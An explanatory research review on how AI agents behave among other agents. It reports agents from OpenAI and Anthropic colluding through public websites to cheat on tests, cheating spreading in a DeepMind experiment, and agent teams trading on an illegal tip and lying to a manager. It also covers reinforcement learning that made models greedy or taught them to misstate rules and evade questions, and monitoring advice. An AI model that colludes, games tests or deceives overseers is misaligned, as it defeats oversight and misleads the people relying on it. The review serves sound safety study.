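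The investigations were also incomplete when OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports in August. Wijk and colleagues did not try to explain how training had produced the behaviour. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of the material, and warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

Later discoveries suggest the behaviour also occurred outside this test. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a Reuters report on thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that used a public wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Volunteers then traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

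According to Anderson, the AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, using public code repositories to do so across separate test runs. One possible explanation is similar subagent training, which Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses, though this is unconfirmed. Another, which Anderson considers more worrying, is that models learn to collude because it earns reward in difficult tasks. In that case, changing subagent training would not remove the cause.

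### How cheating spreads

Agents may also copy one another without being told or asked to. Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematics problems. Some learned to cheat, and cheating spread suddenly through the group. Other agents tried to stop it but lacked the tools.

An agent that sees a teammate cheat successfully could learn that a shortcut exists and that the grader accepts it. Either fact would make cheating more attractive to an agent aiming only for a high score. Alternatively, the agent might cheat because it copies whatever its teammates seem to treat as normal. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by showing agents a teammate's cheat that the grader rejects. If the agents still cheated, it would not be simply because they had learned that cheating gets a high score.

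During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' example may have swayed them because it justified what they were already doing.

### Teams that trade on a secret tip

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. The public advice was to hold a stock, but a private tip revealed that a merger was coming, and trading on the tip would have been illegal. The researchers recorded whether the agents traded on it, hid the reason in their report to a manager, and kept up the deception when the manager asked directly. They tested seven open models with instructions ranging from ethical to ruthless.

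| Outcome, as a share of all runs | One agent | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Traded, then deceived the manager to the end | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were hardly more deceptive than single agents once they had made the illegal trade. Among runs with an illegal trade, about 88% of single-agent runs and 91% of three-agent runs ended in sustained deception. If teams had traded on the tip only as often as single agents, their overall deception rate would have been about 32%. Teams therefore deceived more often mainly because they were more likely to make the illegal trade.

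The difference between teams and single agents was largest when they were told to behave ethically, the instruction that should have protected most against deception. With this instruction and under the strongest pressure, teams had a deception rate 71 percentage points higher than single agents. When both were told to be ruthless, the gap was 19 points.

Social influence could explain the increase, but so could the division of labour. One agent's job was to pass on relevant public and private information, a second recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision. The third agent received the tip as part of a colleague's briefing, which may have made it look like legitimate information. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a single agent the same briefing and recommendation, labelled as its own earlier notes. If it traded as often as the team did, the content of the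 messages would explain the increase without social influence.

Onyame and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on general examples of honesty, such as disclosing harmful instructions and admitting earlier lies, none of which involved insider trading. The fine-tuning cut sustained deception from 31% to 16% for single agents and from 62% to 30% for teams. They then added a second stage, called PACT, in which a smaller model already trained for honesty guided each model's answers word by word. This reduced the rates to 6% for single agents and 15% for teams.

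Honesty fine-tuning roughly halved deception in both single agents and teams. This is evidence against a strong form of the distribution-shift account, in which good habits learned without other agents fail to carry over to teams. But teams still deceived about twice as often as single agents after the first stage, and two and a half times as often after PACT. Teams with honesty fine-tuning were about as deceptive as single agents without it. A developer who tested only single agents would have seen the improvement but missed most of the remaining deception.

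### Training mismatch or social influence

As with the hidden-profile tasks, people have the same faults. They copy others who cheat, follow confident leaders and do unauthorised favours for colleagues, so inexperience with other agents probably isn't the whole explanation. None of these studies compared a model with its base model or with a copy trained among other agents, so they can't show how much fine-tuning contributed.

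The strongest evidence of a training mismatch is OpenAI's finding that its agents improvised channels after learning to collaborate through an official one. The spread of cheating among DeepMind's agents looks more like social influence, though the agents may have just copied a shortcut that worked. The favours could reflect either a training mismatch or social influence, but one instruction easily stopped them, which suggests that the models were not rigidly applying a habit from training.

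Copies of one model behave similarly, so they may be especially open to this kind of influence. Anderson warns that when one copy goes wrong in a particular situation, other copies in that situation are likely to go wrong too, and recommends using a different model, ideally from a different family, as the monitor. Anderson draws this lesson from the OpenAI incident and two others, and also concludes from them that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. In a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, human hackers split the work into harmless-looking pieces and gave them to separate copies of Claude.

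Anderson's third lesson, that rogue groups will tend to adopt more ambitious goals than their members, is more speculative. Anderson argues that agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they will recruit more. The OpenAI agents did seek one another out after getting stuck. But they stayed focused on passing their tests, and Anderson accepts that the evidence from the incident is mixed.

The fourth lesson is that training against one fault may cause another. Subagent training may encourage collusion, and training against adversaries may encourage conflict, as it may have done with Opus 4.7. OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If those exercises contain only impostors, a model could learn to ignore every other agent, including the orchestrator it should obey. To avoid this, the exercises would have to present the same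 instruction sometimes from an agent with authority and sometimes from one without it, and reward the model for telling the two apart.

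## Language models trained by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas

If models do badly among other agents because they were trained with too few of them, training them with more should help. The simplest method is to have models play games with each other and reward each one for its own score. Piche and colleagues did this with small open models from three families, and all of them became greedy.

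### Ten coins and two players

The researchers used three social dilemmas, each lasting ten rounds. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Models' training data contains a great deal about this game, so the researchers disguised it by never naming it and calling the two actions A and B.

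In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls without talking. In Trust-and-Split, they divide ten coins, and each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other player. Each player sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their claims. Both then see the hands and the claims before the next round.

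Suppose the winning hand alternates between the players. A cooperative player claims all ten coins when they are worth 10 to it and none when they are worth 1. A greedy player always claims all ten.

| Points over two rounds | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 100 | 100 |
| Both are greedy | 55 | 55 |
| Only the first is greedy | 105 | 50 |

Greed earns a player 5 extra points whatever the partner does, and lowers the partner's score by 50. It is still a poor strategy against a partner that retaliates, such as one playing tit-for-tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move). Over ten rounds with such a partner, constant greed earns 275 or 325 points, depending on who has the winning hand first, whereas cooperation earns 500.

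### How ordinary training produces greed

Piche and colleagues trained models with a version of GRPO in which each model played a copy of itself and learned only from its own score. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's score started above the greedy level and gradually fell to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models improved briefly before turning to greedy play, while the Llama and Gemma models started badly and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the models told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

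A likely reason is that an untrained partner seldom retaliates consistently. A greedy player then gains 5 extra points, usually without being punished, so training reinforces greed. The partner is a copy of the same model, so it becomes greedy too. Both end up worse off, but if only one went back to cooperating, it would lose another 5 points. By adapting to each other, the models reached the bad equilibrium described earlier.

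Rewarding each model for the two players' combined score solved this problem but made the models exploitable. Pairs trained this way earned 49.9 points each per round in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum of 50. Against a greedy model, however, a model trained this way earned 17.5 points and the greedy model earned 50.6. A cooperative player that claimed all the coins whenever it had the winning hand would have earned 25, so the trained models apparently gave coins away even when the coins were worth more to them than to their opponent.

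The researchers also trained a seven-billion-parameter model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would say that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted such proposals because it reasoned about the arithmetic rather than whether its opponent might be lying. GPT-5 nano fell for similar tricks in a single training run.

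This is adversarial selection, as with the programs trained to beat KataGo. GPT-OSS-120B was too trusting in this game, which fits the distribution-shift account. But both victims ran at low reasoning effort, and a model that checked who had the winning hand would have caught the lie.

### Advantage Alignment

To get cooperation without this weakness, Piche and colleagues adapted a method from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues' *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). It assumes that the opponent is also learning to increase its own reward and prefers actions that pay it more. An agent can then influence its opponent by changing what the opponent's actions are worth. In the version for language models, the training signal for an action in round t is

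$$C_t = A_t^{\text{own}} + \beta\gamma\,A_t^{\text{other}}\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^{\text{own}}$$

The advantage A measures how much better a player did from a given round onwards than in comparable games. Ordinary training uses only the first term, the agent's own advantage. The second term multiplies the other player's advantage by a running total of how well the agent has done. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the second term.

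The second term reinforces actions that help the other player if the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the other player if the agent has been doing badly. Suppose giving up the coins has an advantage of −0.05 for the agent and +0.5 for its partner, and βγ is about 1. With a running total of +0.2, the signal is −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.2 = +0.05, so training encourages giving up the coins. With a total of −0.2, the signal is −0.15, and training discourages it. The agent learns to return good treatment and punish bad treatment. Duque and colleagues' small networks learned something close to tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

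When the strength β was too large, models could raise the second term by doing badly themselves, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. Duque and colleagues also proved that the second term has no effect once the players are at a Nash equilibrium. Constant mutual defection is one such equilibrium, so the method can steer training away from greed but doesn't push players to cooperate once they all always defect.

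Piche and colleagues made two more changes. GRPO normally compares several answers to the same prompt, but two ten-round conversations soon diverge. They therefore started each group of games from the same random seed, so that the players received the same hands, and compared each game with the average of the others in its group. This *group baseline* stops a model from getting credit for lucky hands. The researchers also kept a *buffer* of the model's earlier versions and drew the opponent from it in half the games.

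| Average score per round | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without the buffer | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group baseline | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the second term | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Two greedy players | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

Each change mattered in at least one game, but only the second term mattered in all three. With the buffer but without that term, every run ended in greedy play, so models did not learn to cooperate from training against a range of their own past versions.

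### Payoffs and resistance to exploitation

In Trust-and-Split, the finished models earned these average scores per round over eight training runs:

| Pair | First player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and a greedy model | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and an unconditional cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Two of the eight runs produced greedy models, so the models from the six successful runs must have averaged about 46 against copies of themselves. Models trained with Advantage Alignment lost only a little against greedy ones. The researchers then froze these models and trained a new opponent against each, as they had with GPT-OSS-120B. The new opponents found no way to exploit them and learned to cooperate, which is the best response to a player that retaliates.

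The models exploited unconditional cooperators, more clearly in Split No-Comm, where they earned 134 points to the cooperators' 103. An agent that treats other agents well only because they can retaliate may treat a trusting customer badly.

Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the two splitting games, so the model learned something from training that a short instruction could not provide. But the training may not work as well on other models. All the successful results come from Qwen2.5, and all three runs with the same settings on Olmo 3 broke down and produced malformed text.

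### Co-players that the agent has to work out

In Weis and colleagues' experiments at Google, agents learned to cooperate with no special term in the training signal. The agents were small recurrent networks, not language models, and played 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma per game. Half of their games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple fixed strategies, each defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible results of the previous round. The agents did not know which kind of opponent they had and had to infer it from its moves.

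An agent that adapts to its opponent during the game is vulnerable to *extortion*, in which the opponent cooperates just often enough that the agent does better by cooperating than by defecting. In this version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. Suppose an extorter cooperates 60% of the time if its victim always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. If the victim always cooperates, it averages 0.2 and the extorter averages 1.4, whereas if it defects, both get 0.

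To test this, Weis and colleagues trained an agent against the fixed strategies, froze it, and trained a second agent that learned to extort it. They then put two extorters together and let them continue learning. Each pushed the other towards more cooperation, but with one of the two training algorithms, some pairs later went back to defecting.

Agents that trained only against another learner ended in mutual defection, as Piche and colleagues' language models did. So did agents that trained with the full mixture of opponents but were told each opponent's strategy or that it was another learner. With this information, they didn't need to learn to adapt during a game, so an extorter had no adaptation to exploit. Training with varied opponents therefore produced cooperation only when the agents had to infer whom they faced.

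This may explain why Piche and colleagues' buffer was not enough on its own. A model's earlier versions all come from one training run in which it is becoming greedier, while the random strategies include forgiving, vengeful and erratic players. Alexander Meulemans, a co-author of the Google paper, told VentureBeat that developers could get the same effect with GRPO and a pool of models that differ in their prompts or training. The Google experiments do not show this, because they used no language models and allowed only two moves.

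### Overfitting to one simulated user

The choice of co-player also matters when there is no dilemma. Developers often train assistants with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the customer. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) describe a failure they call simulator collapse. The simulator gives mostly the same few kinds of reply, so the assistant learns narrow tactics that work on those replies but fail with other simulators and real people. For example, if a simulated donor nearly always gives when the assistant mentions children, the assistant learns to mention children and gets no practice with a donor who asks where the money goes.

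In one of their remedies, the simulator spells out a range of possible replies and samples from it. This raised success with unfamiliar simulators by up to 9% compared with training on a single simulator. Training the assistant together with a population of simulators that also learn raised the gain to 14%, and a study with real users found a similar improvement. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports the same fault in agents trained on multi-step tasks. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent's training reward rose while its real competence fell.

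A single fixed simulator can still work well if it behaves enough like a person. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations. Assistants trained with it did better with all nine unfamiliar user models than assistants trained with GPT-5.5, a far more capable model. Similarly, in Overcooked, training with a partner fitted to human play produced better habits than self-play, although the test users in *MIMESIS* were models rather than people.

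### Learning to find liars and learning to lie

*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* provides the best evidence that training among deceptive agents can help. He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games, including a version of Werewolf. In these games, a majority tries to identify one or more hidden players, who try to avoid discovery. The model first imitated winning players and then learned by reinforcement from wins and losses. Its opponent throughout was Gemma-3-27B, a larger model.

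Reinforcement learning raised the model's win rate from 57% to 81% on the three training games and from 40% to 54% on three new ones. The researchers also tested it against Qwen3.8-27B, an opponent it had never played. The table combines all six games.

| Role | Opponent | Wins before reinforcement learning | Wins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the hidden players | Gemma (from training) | 44.4% | 61.1% |
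| Finding the hidden players | Qwen3.8 (new) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hiding | Gemma (from training) | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hiding | Qwen3.8 (new) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model's ability to find hidden players carried over fully to the new opponent, but its ability to hide did not carry over at all. Players on the majority side learned to share what they knew and vote together, which works against any hidden player. The deception had apparently adapted to Gemma's particular weaknesses. The transfer of the defensive skill is encouraging for anyone who wants agents that resist liars.

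Playing the hidden role still changed how the model deceived others. It told fewer outright lies but more often deliberately accused innocent players, since nobody could check an accusation against the record of the game. A similar shift occurred outside the games, in conversations where an assistant had a reason to conceal bad news. After longer training, outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% of conversations, while concealment and evasion rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations did not change significantly, so a test that counted only false statements would have wrongly shown an improvement in honesty.

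The gains on new games were also fragile. With a third more training, the win rate rose to 86% on the training games but fell from 54% to 45% on new games. A repeat of the original training reached 51% on new games early on, then dropped to 38%, slightly below where it started. When one model played both sides, training collapsed after about 90 steps.

### One cooperative agent in a group

A developer cannot train every agent that its model might meet, since other companies build most of them. *You Only Align Once* tested whether a few cooperative agents could improve the rest. Its main game is a team version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which five teammates discuss each move and then vote. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, without reinforcement learning, on cooperative arguments written by a stronger model. Placing one such "seed" agent among four unmodified teammates raised cooperation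 from 24.8% to 62.2%.

The seed worked mainly by persuasion. When it could only announce its vote, cooperation fell to 38%. A similar agent trained to argue for defection cut cooperation in a group of Llama models from 62% to 13%.

Seeds had much less effect in a simulated market where agents traded in pairs. Neutral agents completed 35% of their trades with one another when there were no seeds and 38% when half the population were seeds, though the latter figure rose to 55% late in the simulation. Most commercial dealings are closer to this market than to a team discussion. The seeds' training examples left out any reasoning that called for retaliation, so the seeds may be as easy to exploit as the unconditional cooperators in Trust-and-Split.

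### The case against training among other agents

Some AI safety researchers have long worried that training among other agents may be one of the most dangerous ways to build a powerful system. Competition with other people probably helped make humans deceptive, manipulative and keen on power. A system that learns only to answer questions or do limited tasks might never develop such traits. Rewards may also give developers less control over agents that learn from one another. Evolution selected only for reproduction, but people living in groups developed language. Agents in a rich social environment could likewise develop motives that nobody chose and that later fine-tuning might not remove.

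The experiments support part of this worry. Piche and colleagues' models became greedy when rewarded for their own score, and the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B learned to lie about the rules without being told to. Haggling made Miceli-Barone and colleagues' models less honest, and Anthropic dropped some of Opus 4.7's business and adversarial training after linking it to dishonesty. Practice doesn't guarantee protection either, since the hardened Go programs still lost to new versions of an attack they had trained against.

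One reply is that honesty and fairness also developed among people who had to deal with one another, so social pressure can produce good traits as well as bad ones. The experiments support this too, and they show which training conditions led to each result. Piche and colleagues trained the same model on the same games, and it became greedy with one training signal and mostly reciprocal with another. Weis and colleagues kept the reward the same, and the model learned to defect or cooperate depending on its co-players. In the study by He and colleagues, the model learned sound habits from one role and evasive ones from the other.

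I find no reason in these results to treat training among other agents as either a remedy or a danger in itself.

The effect of training language models by reinforcement learning in social dilemmas depends on the objective and the co-players. This training is hard to use as a general remedy because a developer has to choose both correctly without knowing whom the model will meet. Advantage Alignment also needs every player's rewards during training, which are available in a simulation but not in a real market.

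Changing the rules of a social dilemma can make language models cooperate more without further training. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes tests of language models in four social dilemmas, scored so that a result near 0 means everyone defects. The models averaged 0.072 with no special rules, 0.587 when the game was repeated, 0.695 when a mediator could act for the players, and 0.801 when players could make binding contracts. Much of the models' defection was therefore a response to incentives rather than a lack of experience with other agents.

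### From ten coins to a real market

Piche and colleagues established that ordinary reinforcement learning can make language models greedy, and the result held across three model families and three games. However, two-player games with known payoffs provide little evidence about how often this happens in commercial training.

Whether reciprocity works depends heavily on the game's payoffs. In the coin game, a player with the losing hand gains 5 points by being greedy and loses 50 in the next round if its partner retaliates, so greed is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 10%. If the coins were worth 6 to that player instead of 1, greed would gain 30 points and be worthwhile at any chance below 60%. Retaliation also requires the two to meet again and the victim to know what happened. Trust-and-Split guarantees both by keeping the same partners for ten rounds and revealing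 every hand. A buyer who deals with a supplier once, or never learns that the goods were overpriced, cannot play tit-for-tat.

Social dilemmas are harder still in groups. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends Advantage Alignment to any number of players by summing the second term over all the other players. But in a large group, defecting to punish one cheat may hurt everyone else as well. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, which reports on a 2024 contest with varied partners and situations, found that agents did especially poorly where they had to persuade others or enforce norms.

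The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that test awareness is a particular risk in simulated games that look nothing like the work agents now do. It recommends separately measuring the abilities and tendencies that make up cooperation, because a cooperative result in one game does not show what caused it. For a model trained with Advantage Alignment, that would mean checking whether it detects broken promises, retaliates in proportion, and deals fairly with those who cannot retaliate.
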